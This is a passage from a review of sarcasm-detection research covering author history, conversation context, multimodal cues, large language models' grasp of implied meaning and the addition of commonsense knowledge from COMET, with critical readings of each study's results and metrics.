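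They ran the models on two datasets. One has 27,177 tweets labelled by their authors' hashtags, such as #sarcasm and #irony, which the researchers removed from both the tweets and the histories. The other has 701 tweets labelled by majority vote among three annotators. The table gives the F1 of the best model of each type.

| Model receives | Hashtag dataset | Annotated dataset | Annotated dataset, relabelled by hashtag |
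|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 | – |
| History only | 0.922 | 0.546 | 0.827 |
| Tweet and history | 0.934 | 0.739 | – |

On the hashtag dataset, a model given only the author's earlier tweets beat one given the tweet itself. The researchers infer that some people are disposed to be sarcastic and others aren't, and that their earlier tweets show this. But such a model must give nearly the same label to everything an author posts at around the same time, so it could score 0.922 only if few authors in the dataset supplied both sarcastic and sincere tweets. As in Bamman and Smith's data, the model may mostly have been classifying authors rather than tweets.

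On the annotated dataset, the author's history alone predicted sarcasm poorly, and adding it to the tweet raised the score by less than three points. To find out why, Oprea and Magdy compared the annotators' labels with the hashtags. The annotators had labeled 217 of the 407 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag as not sarcastic, and only 2 of the 294 tweets without one as sarcastic. When the researchers used the hashtags as labels instead, the four history-only models scored between 0.772 and 0.827. Oprea and Magdy conclude that an author's history predicts whether the author intends sarcasm but not whether readers perceive it.

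This conclusion is plausible, but the relabelling experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The test set had only 62 tweets, and relabelling raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%. The researchers do not say whether their F1 is for the sarcastic label or an average over both labels. If it is for the sarcastic label, then calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.43 with the annotators' labels and 0.73 with the hashtags. That rise of 0.30 is slightly larger than the best history-only model's rise of 0.28. The large hashtag dataset is better evidence, because calling every tweet in it sarcastic would score only about 0.72.

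### Context or shortcut?

A person's habits are evidence about what they mean. People often assume, for example, that a friend who is always joking is joking now. An author's rate of sarcasm is likewise legitimate context, but it becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label far better in the dataset than it would elsewhere, as happens when the sarcastic and sincere texts come from different people.

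In SARC, an author's measured rate of sarcasm partly depends on how often they tag it. If two people are equally sarcastic but only one regularly adds "/s", that person will have more comments labelled sarcastic. Datasets like *iSarcasm*, in which people labelled their own untagged tweets, could help separate how often someone is sarcastic from how often they tag it.

Another test would use sarcastic and sincere posts by the same people. A classifier could not separate these using an author's overall rate of sarcasm, but it might using what the author has said about the subject. The students who judged the Reddit comment about Ted Cruz changed their minds because the commenter had repeatedly criticised Cruz, not because the commenter was often sarcastic. The models above compress a person's history into 2, 15 or 100 numbers before they process the post, so they probably lose most such details.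 In the election example, they might retain that an author of "Great." often jokes, but not which candidate the author supported.

### Adding the earlier messages

Earlier messages help show what a remark refers to. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) gives the example of a tweet explaining that window shades stay open during take-off and landing so that people can see any fire after an accident. Someone replies that this is "awesome" and one more reason to feel great about flying. Without the first tweet, the reply could come from someone who loves flying.

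The researchers trained LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Some models received only the reply, while others used one network for the earlier message and another for the reply. In the "linked" version, the reply network starts from the other network's summary, so the earlier message affects how it processes the reply. Another version weights each sentence by how much it seems to matter. The table averages the F1 scores for the two labels, on debate forum posts labelled by readers and on tweets and Reddit comments labelled by their authors.

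| Model | Debate forums | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, reply only | 67.5 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Linked networks, reply and earlier message | 71.9 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Sentence weights, reply only | 69.8 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| Sentence weights, reply and earlier message | 70.3 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Ghosh and colleagues report that context raised the F1 for sarcasm by 6 to 11 points on debate posts and tweets (the first two rows). But a network with sentence weights achieved much of the same gain from the reply alone, and adding the earlier message raised its score by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. Part of the apparent benefit of context again comes from comparing against a weak model that lacked it.

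How the classifier receives the context matters too. When the researchers put both messages into a single basic network, the average on debate posts fell from 67.5 to 65.8. They suggest that merging the messages too early blurs the contrast between them. A simpler classifier, which used word counts and lists of sarcasm markers, scored 72.6 on Reddit without the earlier message and 66.6 with it. A network trained on Reddit and tested on debate posts also did slightly worse with the earlier message.

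Showing the network the earlier message helped more when sarcasm was rarer. With four sincere Reddit comments for every sarcastic one, the earlier message raised the F1 for sarcasm from 39 to 45, mainly because the network found 35% of the sarcastic comments instead of 27.5%. Results on the balanced datasets that most researchers use may therefore understate how much the conversation helps.

For the debate posts, Ghosh and colleagues also tried adding the message after the reply. That message can show how a reader took the reply, but a system that judges posts as they appear would not have it yet. Adding it raised scores compared with the reply alone, but no more than adding the earlier message did.

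### What the thread leaves out

Many of the remaining errors were on texts that required knowledge the conversation didn't contain either, a type of error the researchers call "Missing Background Knowledge". In one exchange, a user says that their side argues only for equal marriage for same-sex couples. The sarcastic reply is about how that side defines "equal protection" under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The thread shows the topic, but the reader has to know the constitutional argument already. Other replies depended on how a footballer had played in recent games, which changes from week to week.

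A comparison with human readers supports this. Ghosh and colleagues asked crowdworkers which sentences of the earlier message had provoked a sarcastic reply. In 41% of 85 exchanges from the debate forums, the network gave its highest weight to the sentence that most of them chose. In another exchange, about a man who had died fighting in Ukraine, some workers also picked the sentence saying that Russia was fuelling the conflict. The network gave that sentence little weight. The researchers think these workers used their knowledge of world politics.

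Some errors were unrelated to missing knowledge. About three quarters of the sarcastic debate posts that one network missed were at least five sentences long, so the sarcastic sentence was surrounded by ordinary argument.

### The 2020 competition

Two years later, a competition let researchers compare many ways of using a thread. *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* (Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan, 2020) describes the systems of 14 teams. The teams had 5,000 tweets and 4,400 Reddit comments for training, and every text came with at least two earlier messages.

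The winning team scored a macro-F1 of 0.931 on Twitter and 0.834 on Reddit, against 0.791 and 0.750 for the second-placed systems. It combined models given different amounts of the conversation, but the organisers attribute its lead mostly to extra training data, which the team made from unlabelled conversations using BERT's estimate of whether one message follows another. Across the teams, the organisers found little benefit from more than three earlier messages, and longer threads sometimes lowered scores.

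The Twitter score may also be inflated. The organisers found sincere tweets by searching for hashtags such as #happy and #sad, so the sincere and sarcastic tweets came from different searches. On Reddit, they took the sincere test comments from the same threads as the sarcastic ones, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the topic.

A BERT model that used only the reply came seventh of the 12 systems on Reddit, with a score of 0.679. All five systems below it used at least one earlier message. On Twitter it came 12th of 14. These rankings reflect differences between models as well as the effect of context, so one team's comparison of the same model with and without the thread is a better guide.

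In *Transformer-based Context-aware Sarcasm Detection in Conversation Threads from Social Media*, Dong, Li and Choi (2020) used the language model RoBERTa. Giving it the whole thread raised its F1 from 75.2 to 78.3 on Twitter and from 67.4 to 74.4 on Reddit. This is some of the clearest evidence that the conversation helps a capable model, although the gain was only 1.1 points on texts held out from the training data. Dong and colleagues attribute the large gain on Reddit to the longer threads in the test.

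Their examples show that context can help or hurt. In one tweet, the writer looks forward to the "annual Tubies Awards livestream". The model recognised the sarcasm only when it also received the earlier messages, which complain about YouTube's yearly celebration video. In another thread, a politician demands an investigation into intelligence shared with the broadcaster NBC, someone mocks him, and a third person writes a sarcastic reply. The model classified this reply correctly from its text alone but made a mistake when it also received the thread. The researchers suspect that the reply already contained enough clues and the thread only added noise.

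The three best systems missed the same 80 of the 1,800 Reddit test comments. The organisers found that many of these comments were about particular subjects, such as baseball teams, internet bills and vaccination, and found no link between the errors and thread length. This fits the earlier error analysis, since a thread about a baseball team rarely explains how the team has been playing.

### Voice and picture

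A listener also hears the speaker's tone and sees their face, and a transcript loses both. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUStARD, 690 short clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, with the lines that came before each one. In one scene from *Friends*, Joey asks whether Rachel called the police, she answers that they took the woman to lunch, and Chandler says, "Ah! Your own brand of vigilante justice."

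The researchers trained a classifier on words, sound, picture, or combinations of them. They tested it on clips with characters it had seen in training, and then on *Friends* after training it only on the other shows. The table gives F-scores weighted by how common each label is. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Input | Same characters | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Sound | 64.6 | 62.7 |
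| Picture | 67.4 | 53.6 |
| Words and picture | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Words and sound | 66.2 | 63.1 |

The picture was the most useful single input when the classifier had seen the characters before, and almost useless when it had not. Castro and colleagues suggest that their picture features, from an object-recognition network, mainly helped the classifier identify the character. This can reveal the label, because some characters, such as Dorothy from *The Golden Girls*, are sarcastic in all their clips. Tone of voice carried over much better to new characters, so it may be a real sign of sarcasm. The sarcastic remarks that the classifier recognised only with the help of sound tended to have a higher average pitch.

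Adding the preceding lines barely changed the text-only score when the characters were familiar, and lowered it from 59.8 to 54.1 when they were new. The researchers averaged the numerical representations of those lines, which discards their order, so the result is weak evidence about how useful dialogue could be. Newer work still uses both tests. *MuVaC* (2026) tests on familiar characters and on *Friends*, and also on MUStARD++, an extended set of 1,202 clips. *Beyond Isolated Utterances* (2026) uses MUStARD and MUStARD++ to test models that read a remark together with its dialogue, because the preceding lines in MUStARD often determine the label.

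Wang, Zhang and Jing (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?*, asked four language models that accept images whether 2,409 Twitter posts, each combining text with a picture, were sarcastic. The models were not trained for the task. GPT-4o mini was right on 65.9% of the posts, compared with 60.2% for answering "not sarcastic" every time. The other three scored between 41.1% and 44.2%. The lowest, LLaVA, had an F1 of 57.4, almost exactly the score for calling every post sarcastic, so it evidently did little to tell the posts apart.

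Wang and colleagues then added a list of the objects in each picture, with their colours and shapes, and related concepts from a database of commonsense facts. GPT-4o mini's score rose to 75.3%. The object list could only make information already in the picture easier to use, and the researchers did not test it separately from the concepts. All four models are well behind those of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

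### The privacy cost of author profiles

Earlier messages are normally visible to anyone who reads the post, but an author profile requires much more data. To judge a single comment, CASCADE needs the person's other comments and an estimate of traits such as neuroticism. Bamman and Smith downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per author and guessed each author's gender from their first name. Posting in public does not imply consent to a personality assessment, and a company that stored such profiles to detect sarcasm could use them for other purposes.

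Profiles can also make a classifier treat people differently for the same words. Bamman and Smith's classifier could label a borderline reply sarcastic if a man wrote it and sincere if a woman did, because being male counted towards sarcasm. In a survey of public opinion, this could distort what the women in the sample appear to think. A moderation system could remove one person's post and leave another's identical post up.

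Author profiles help least when the author has few earlier posts. CASCADE often failed on authors with few earlier comments. Oprea and Magdy could recover both the tweet and its author's history for only 701 of the 3,200 tweets in the annotated dataset, because people had deleted tweets, accounts were no longer available, or Twitter returned no earlier posts.

Less intrusive information may do nearly as well. In the politics forum, two counts per author scored 77.6, higher than the 75.0 for CASCADE's style and personality profile. The counts still reveal something about a person, but much less than an estimate of their neuroticism. A system could also search an author's earlier posts only for remarks on the same subject, such as the commenter's criticisms of Ted Cruz, and keep no profile, though it would still need access to everything the person had posted.

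## How much of the missing knowledge do large language models already hold?

Many of the classifiers described so far learned only from a few thousand labelled texts. Large language models have already been trained on far more text. Baichuan 2, a Chinese model used in one of the tests below, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Large language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Nobody labels the texts or explains any facts, but general knowledge improves the predictions. Someone who knows why burglars wear gloves can complete "The burglar wore gloves, so the police found no" more reliably than someone who knows only English grammar. Training therefore favours parameters that encode such facts, as long as enough texts depend on them.

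The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* gives the example "We need another Einstein in our time." A reader has to know that Einstein stands for genius to see that the writer thinks it is lacking today. A few thousand labelled tweets may never mention Einstein, but the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a large language model mention him often.

Stored knowledge can't replace situational context, because a model applies the same parameters to every text. It might help a model estimate how many posts that say "Great." after an election are sarcastic, but not which ones.

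### Questions answered indirectly

Indirect answers are a convenient test of stored knowledge because the exchange usually contains all the situational context a reader needs. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used exchanges such as the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer "I wore gloves." A reader must know that gloves prevent fingerprints to understand that the answer means "no".

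The researchers took 600 exchanges from an existing collection, each implying either yes or no, and wrote two versions of each. In one pair, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and Juan responds "I have to work". One version adds that this means no, and the other that it means yes. A model passes if it gives the correct version a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers asked them to answer yes or no. They ran every test in six different wordings. Five people also judged each exchange and were right 86.2% of the time on average. Some of their errors came from ambiguous exchanges, and others from wrong labels.

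| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, further trained on conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| The same model after instruction training | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Without examples, the models that had only learned to predict text scored between 51% and 61%. Further training on conversations did not help BlenderBot. Instruction training, in which developers train a finished language model further on tasks that come with written instructions, helped only when each example had a different instruction. Most models trained this way scored above 70%, while those trained with one instruction for each whole dataset stayed near chance.

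Cohere's two models allow the cleanest comparison because Cohere made one from the other. With five examples in the input, the instruction-trained version led by ten points. The examples probably showed it what form the answer should take rather than how to interpret indirect answers, since its score did not fall when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels.

Instruction training uses far less text than the original training, so it is unlikely to have taught the model what gloves do or why people who have to get up early go home. The original model probably already held most of these facts but did not use them when choosing between "yes" and "no". This inference is slightly uncertain because most of the companies have not published how they trained their models.

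GPT-4's score rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the average person, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In one example, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus but it is unreliable. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt when it answered directly, but right with five of them when it reasoned first. However, reasoning lowered the score of text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, from 74.5% to 67.3%.

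The researchers also sorted some of the exchanges by what a reader needs to know. In 47 of them, the wording implies nearly the same thing in any context, as when someone asked whether they know all these people answers "Some." In another 94, the reader has to supply a particular fact, as when a guest who is offered a nightcap replies "I've gotta get up early." Both people and models tended to do worse on the second group. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's instruction-trained model came mostly from the first group, which tests conventions of language, while the two models did about equally well on the second, which also requires facts about life.

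### Implied meaning in newer models

Much smaller models now do about as well on these 600 exchanges as GPT-4 did when it answered directly. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 80.3% for Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) and 82.7% for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then had Qwen3-14B invent situations in which somebody implies something, and discarded the half that the model rated lowest. The model then wrote out reasoning that compared what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. After training on this material, it scored 86.5%. The same procedure without the comparison gave 84.3%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size.

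The model itself generated all the training material except some instructions and examples, so the training can hardly have added facts about the world. It must mainly have changed how the model used the facts it had already stored. The exchanges had been public for years, so newer models may have already seen some of them. That could inflate all the Qwen scores, but it doesn't explain why the same model improved.

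Models remain further behind people on tests with more than two possible answers. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" is probably a request to close the window if a timid guest asks it of a host sitting beside an open one. The model receives the question, the situation and five possible meanings. On 400 difficult items, people were right 88% of the time, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%.

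Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the items. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, which raises the human score. For the difficult set, they favoured items on which people disagreed with the answer GPT-4o had written, which probably lowers the scores of similar models. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

Some errors do not come from missing facts. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it gave the word "confidently" too much weight. Asking models to write an explanation before answering made little difference to most of them. More detailed instructions on how to interpret a remark raised the score of the small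 GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73% on the full set, but did little for larger models. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) likewise reports that larger models come closer to people's interpretations.

The gap between models and people is widest in real conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people recognised 271 implied statements, including 50 from recorded telephone conversations. On exchanges that people wrote for research, GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implied statements and people recognised 91%. On the telephone conversations, people recognised 78%, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and the other leading models in the comparison recognised below 50%.

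Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. In one conversation, "We're close to the golf course" is supposed to imply that the speaker's family golfs near home, but a careful listener might say that this does not follow. The implied statement counts as true in every item, so the test rewards models that accept implications readily and penalises cautious ones. The human score also comes from a different task. People used a seven-point scale to rate how likely each statement was, and the researchers counted an above-average rating as recognition, whereas the models had to answer "true" or "false".

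The researchers then hid the exchanges and asked the models whether the statements were true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still accepted every statement of one type. One example was "Not all places nail them for tax", which the speaker had implied by saying that some places do. That statement is plausible even without the exchange. Models can therefore reach the right answer from stored knowledge without interpreting the speaker's words, much as they can by using a shortcut in a dataset.

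People also withdraw an implication when the speaker takes it back. If someone says that a friend was looking for help and then adds that the friend must be done by now, the listener no longer concludes that help is needed. On the telephone conversations, people recognised the implication and then lowered their rating in 72% of cases. The best model, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, did so in 40%, and GPT-5.4 in 32%. GPT-5.4 also scored 32% when the speaker strengthened the implication, but this figure may be too low because the model's confidence was estimated from ten answers. If it had already answered "true" all ten times, its measured confidence could not rise.

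### Large untrained models against small trained ones

Sarcasm is a harder test, because the text does not always describe the situation it comments on. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven large language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku, with smaller models such as RoBERTa on six sarcasm datasets. The smaller models were trained on labelled examples from each dataset. The large ones were instructed to answer "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic", sometimes with two labelled examples similar to the text.

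Zhang and colleagues concluded that large language models did worse than trained classifiers such as RoBERTa. RoBERTa's average F1 was 71.3 out of 100 across two sets of debate-forum posts and iSarcasmEval, compared with 65.0 for GPT-4 Turbo without examples and 69.7 with them. But these averages appear to mix two measures. The large models' scores are for the "sarcastic" label alone, which one can check from their precision and recall, while the trained models' scores look like averages over both labels.

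The difference matters most for iSarcasmEval, where only about one test text in eight was sarcastic. With two examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 34 of the 38 sarcastic texts but also flagged 58 of the 261 others. Its F1 for "sarcastic" is therefore only 52.3, but its average over both labels works out at about 69, compared with RoBERTa's published 63.5. On accuracy, which is easier to compare, GPT-4 Turbo was ahead on the smaller set of debate posts (73.3% against 70.1%), behind on the larger one (74.5% against 80.7%) and level on iSarcasmEval (79.3% against 78.9%). These accuracies put GPT-4 Turbo much closer to the trained models than the averages do.

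The smallest language models did far worse, though their F1 scores partly hide this. Without examples, LLaMA 3-8B labeled nearly every text sarcastic. Half the texts in the larger set of debate posts were sarcastic, so it scored an F1 of 67.2 there, although its accuracy was only 52.1%. On iSarcasmEval, labeling nearly every text sarcastic gave it an accuracy of 13.4%.

During training, RoBERTa also learned the habits of each dataset's authors and annotators. A language model that receives only an instruction cannot learn these habits, so it could score lower than RoBERTa even if it had much more world knowledge.

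### Does step-by-step reasoning help with sarcasm?

In SarcasmBench, the large models did better when they gave only a label than when they reasoned step by step. Zhang and colleagues say this is because people grasp sarcasm as a whole rather than by logical steps. Yao and colleagues had also found that reasoning could lower scores. *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces those results and compares them with a different way of reasoning.

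Their prompt first asks the model to summarise the text and then to answer six questions:

1. What does the text imply beyond its literal meaning?
2. What does it presuppose, meaning what does it take for granted? ("The king of France is bald", for instance, takes for granted that France has a king.)
3. What does the speaker hope to achieve?
4. Is the tone positive or negative?
5. Is the speaker pretending to an attitude?
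6. How does the literal meaning differ from the implied one?

The model then receives its own analysis, reconsiders it and decides whether the text is sarcastic. The questions can lead the model to write down the unstated fact that a remark like the film sentence depends on.

The table shows accuracy on the tweets from the 2018 irony competition and on the sitcom lines in MUStARD. The first two columns of scores come from Yao and colleagues.

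| | Label only | Step by step | Six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, GPT-4o | 64.0% | 58.9% | **86.7%** |
| Tweets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 71.6% | **81.5%** |
| Tweets, LLaMA-3-8B | 49.4% | 49.4% | **78.2%** |
| Sitcoms, GPT-4o | 67.2% | 58.1% | **79.4%** |
| Sitcoms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | **74.8%** | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| Sitcoms, LLaMA-3-8B | **54.6%** | 54.2% | 53.5% |

Answering six questions in order is also step-by-step reasoning, so the claim that sarcasm resists such reasoning can't fully explain the results. What the model reasons about seems to matter more. With the general step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 58.9% accuracy and 0.52 macro-F1 on the tweets. Together, these scores imply that it missed roughly three quarters of the ironic tweets in that test set. General instructions to reason carefully may therefore lead a model to analyse the literal meaning, whereas the six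 questions direct it to look for another one.

The size of the gains is less certain. Yao and colleagues had not published their code, so Lee and colleagues compared their own runs with another team's, which may have differed in more than the prompt. LLaMA-3-8B's 49.4% on the tweets is below the 60% it would have got by always answering "not sarcastic", so part of its improvement may come from correcting a bias toward one answer rather than from better interpretation. It gained nothing on the sitcom lines, even though it received the preceding dialogue.

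The 2018 tweets also suit stored knowledge unusually well, because the organisers had removed those whose irony readers could understand only with more context. The 86.7% score shows how well a model can do with general knowledge when little else is missing, but it does not predict results on tweets that people wrote for their friends.

Yi and colleagues used a related method with GPT and Gemini models. The model writes out knowledge relevant to the irony, then answers several prompts that include this knowledge, and a vote among its answers decides the label. On six datasets, the method did better than six others that use no labelled examples and nearly as well as three models trained on those datasets.

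Tests of newer models don't settle whether reasoning helps. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorted the sarcastic MUStARD lines into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and raging, and asked five models to name the type or answer "not sarcastic". Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for all five. Llama 4 Maverick went from 34.2% to 50.3%, and Gemini 2.5 from 46.8% to 53.0%. But about half of MUStARD's lines are not sarcastic, so always answering "not sarcastic" would score about 50%.

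Macro-F1, which counts each type equally, fell with reasoning for three of the five models. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 91% of the sincere lines correctly, but no more than a third of the lines in any type of sarcasm. This again suggests that reasoning can make a model interpret text more literally. Gemini 2.5, with a prompt about emotions, had the highest macro-F1 of the models at 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a person who labelled the lines independently. Part of the gap may be due to the missing audio, since a transcript does not show whether someone is raging or deadpan.

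### Where stored knowledge runs out

A fact that appears in only a few texts has little influence on a model's parameters. Thousands of articles discuss Ted Cruz and Terri Schiavo, so any large model has probably stored enough to follow a remark about them. It is much less likely to know a village's headteacher or a reserve footballer. Many sarcastic posts are about such people, because writers can rely on their friends to know them.

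A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rare fact. The model may have stored the fact but need to reason before it can recall it, as Gemini-3-Pro sometimes did.

Large language models have no information about events after their training ends, and the older facts they hold can then lead to wrong labels. If a football club wins its league one year and finishes last the next, a model whose training data stops after the first season could reasonably label a fan's post at the end of the second, "Another season to remember", as sincere when it is probably sarcastic.

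Local varieties of a language pose a different problem, because their words can have different meanings. Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, cites earlier work on Nigerian Pidgin, where "ginger" can mean motivation. The paper's main example, "You don try well well," is warm praise at a graduation but bitter sarcasm when said to a mechanic who has returned a faulty car for the third time. Understanding the remark therefore takes more than fluency in Pidgin.

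Achi tested three models on 30 such remarks, most of them with a description of the situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the variety (Standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin or a mixture) in only 10 cases. With definitions of these categories and other guidance, it got 22 right. Achi argues that failing to recognise the variety leads to further errors, since switching into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. The other scores do not support this, because the model identified the speaker's intention in 26 of the 30 cases with or without the guidance. It also correctly judged whether the remark was ironic in 28 of 29 cases without the guidance and 27 with it. The guidance seems mainly to have taught the model where Achi draws the line between categories.

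One of the remaining errors did involve local knowledge. A joke that mentioned a junction known for protests was really a call to gather there, but the model classified it as a warning.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do better on general tests, scored lower overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Achi concludes that general ability does not predict cultural competence, but thirty items and one run per model are too few to establish that. Achi wrote and labelled every item alone, and designed the scheme for a commercial media-monitoring product. The descriptions spell out the situation more fully than a real post would, so Achi expects lower accuracy on real posts.

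In the survey of subjective language, scores are lower for English from countries where it is mostly a second language. The cause could be unfamiliar words, unfamiliar facts or different ideas of what counts as sarcastic, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Finding the cause of an error

When a language model mislabels a text whose label depends on background knowledge, the model may not have learned the relevant fact, it may have learned the fact but not used it, or the text may be too ambiguous for anyone to label with certainty. These causes need different fixes, and a few simple checks can help distinguish them.

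| Cause | Example | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is not stored | The joke about the protest junction, if the model does not know the place | The model can't answer a direct question about the fact, even after reasoning, but labels the text correctly when the fact is in the input |
| The fact is stored but not used | The bus that "you can't rely on" | The model answers the direct question correctly but mislabels the text, and reasoning or a better prompt corrects it |
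| The text does not settle the label | "Great." after an election | Well-informed readers who see only the text disagree or guess, and the same words carry different labels |

None of these checks is conclusive. A direct question can help the model retrieve a fact it would not otherwise have used. Adding a fact to the input can also hint at the answer, since people rarely mention something like a mechanic's third failed repair unless it matters. Readers who agree on what a text means may still have misunderstood its author.

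Some errors fit none of these three categories. When a model labels an offer to carry someone's shopping as an insult, it has the relevant facts and applies them, but infers more than the situation supports. Better calibration, rather than more knowledge, would fix this.

The distinction also helps predict which old errors a stronger model should correct. A current language model should recognise many of the sarcastic tweets that Parde and Nielsen's classifier missed because it lacked world knowledge. Other sarcastic tweets it missed conveyed no sarcasm without their hashtags. If the current model also recognised most of those, without labelling many sincere tweets sarcastic, the most likely explanation would be that its training data had included the original tweets.

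## Does it help to supply facts from outside the text?

If a model mislabels a joke because it hasn't learned what a particular junction is known for, the obvious fix is to add that fact to the input. Researchers have taken such facts from collections of everyday knowledge, web searches and other models. In sarcasm detection, adding them has changed scores by anything from a slight drop to a gain of more than nine points.

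### Everyday knowledge from COMET

People with an exam at seven in the morning usually want an early night, but they rarely write this down. Researchers have therefore recorded large numbers of such facts. ATOMIC is a collection of short entries that link an everyday event to something that usually goes with it, such as what the person involved will want next. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi put its size at 1.33 million entries. No collection can cover every event that people post about, so COMET, a language model trained on these entries, generates new ones. Given an event and a type of relation, it produces a likely answer. The relations include xWant (what the person wants afterwards), xEffect (what happens to them) and xReact (how they feel).

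Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested whether such answers help a classifier detect sarcasm. For each text, COMET generated a want and an effect, both as fragments. For a remark that someone should have put a $125 million termination payout in each contract, it wrote "to save money". The researchers used BERT to turn each fragment into a full sentence, something like "they wanted to save money". DistilBERT then converted the text and the two generated sentences into lists of 768 numbers each. A graph network, in which connected items exchange information, combined the lists, and a final layer chose the label. The researchers let information flow in both directions or in only one, and compared each version with DistilBERT alone.

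| Accuracy | Headlines | Tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT alone | 96.13% | **69.09%** | **67.95%** |
| With COMET, both directions | 96.16% | 67.88% | 67.50% |
| With COMET, text to generated sentences | 96.14% | 68.66% | 67.35% |
| With COMET, generated sentences to text | **96.18%** | 68.40% | 67.54% |

Adding COMET's sentences barely changed accuracy on the headlines and slightly lowered it on the tweets and Reddit comments. Classifiers with and without these sentences gave the same label to more than 90% of the texts in every dataset.

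To find out why, the researchers hid parts of the combined input. Hiding the text changed the classifier's confidence by 27.99% on average, while hiding the generated sentences changed it by only 1.38%, so the classifier had evidently learned to ignore them. In another test, the final layer received only the generated sentences. Accuracy stayed at about 67% if the graph network had first mixed information from the text into them, and fell to 55% if it had not. Half the texts were sarcastic, so guessing would give 50%. The generated sentences, which describe a typical want and a typical effect, therefore contain very little evidence of sarcasm by themselves.

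Some of the generated sentences were useful. For the tweet "final at 7am, I'm ready", COMET wrote that the person wants to go to bed and has to go to work, which captures the conflict. But for a tweet that combined a film about murder with "merry christmas", it wrote that the person wants to have fun and gets tired, which doesn't explain why murder is an odd choice for Christmas.

Of the texts that the classifier got wrong only when it had COMET's sentences, 65% of the tweets, 84% of the headlines and 97% of the Reddit comments were sincere. The researchers conclude that the sentences are irrelevant to sincere texts and distract the classifier. However, a classifier that had become more likely to label any text sarcastic would show the same pattern, and the researchers do not report how many sarcastic texts their classifier recognised only with COMET's sentences.

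### Why other researchers found gains

Li, Pan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Sarcasm Detection with Commonsense Knowledge* (2021). They also used COMET, compared two ways of selecting from its output, and added a module that combines the selected knowledge with the text. They report that the system was effective on two sets of tweets and one set of Reddit comments.

In *Just Like a Human Would, Direct Access to Sarcasm*, Min, Li and colleagues (2023) later reran that system alongside others, including their own. Their method adds COMET's predicted effect and feeling to the end of the text. For example, after a remark about being happy that the car has broken down, it adds words to the effect that the speaker may lose money and feels sad. A classifier can then compare the sad feeling with the happy one. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.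 It includes DC-Net, which uses a list of positive and negative words instead of COMET, for comparison.

| System | 2018 competition tweets | *iSarcasm* | Tweets labelled by hashtag | Debate forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-Net, no COMET | 69.6 | 58.7 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 70.2 | 59.6 | **83.0** | 77.5 |
| Min and colleagues | **70.7** | **61.2** | 82.3 | **78.8** |
| Min and colleagues, without effects | 70.0 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
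| Min and colleagues, without feelings | 70.4 | 59.5 | 81.8 | 78.5 |

The systems in the first three rows differ in much more than their use of COMET, so the gaps between them do not show what COMET contributes. In the last two rows, which are a better guide, removing one of the two additions lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The largest drops were on *iSarcasm*, where scores are also the least stable because it has only 887 test texts, most of them sincere. Min and colleagues did not remove both additions at once, which would have shown COMET's full contribution.

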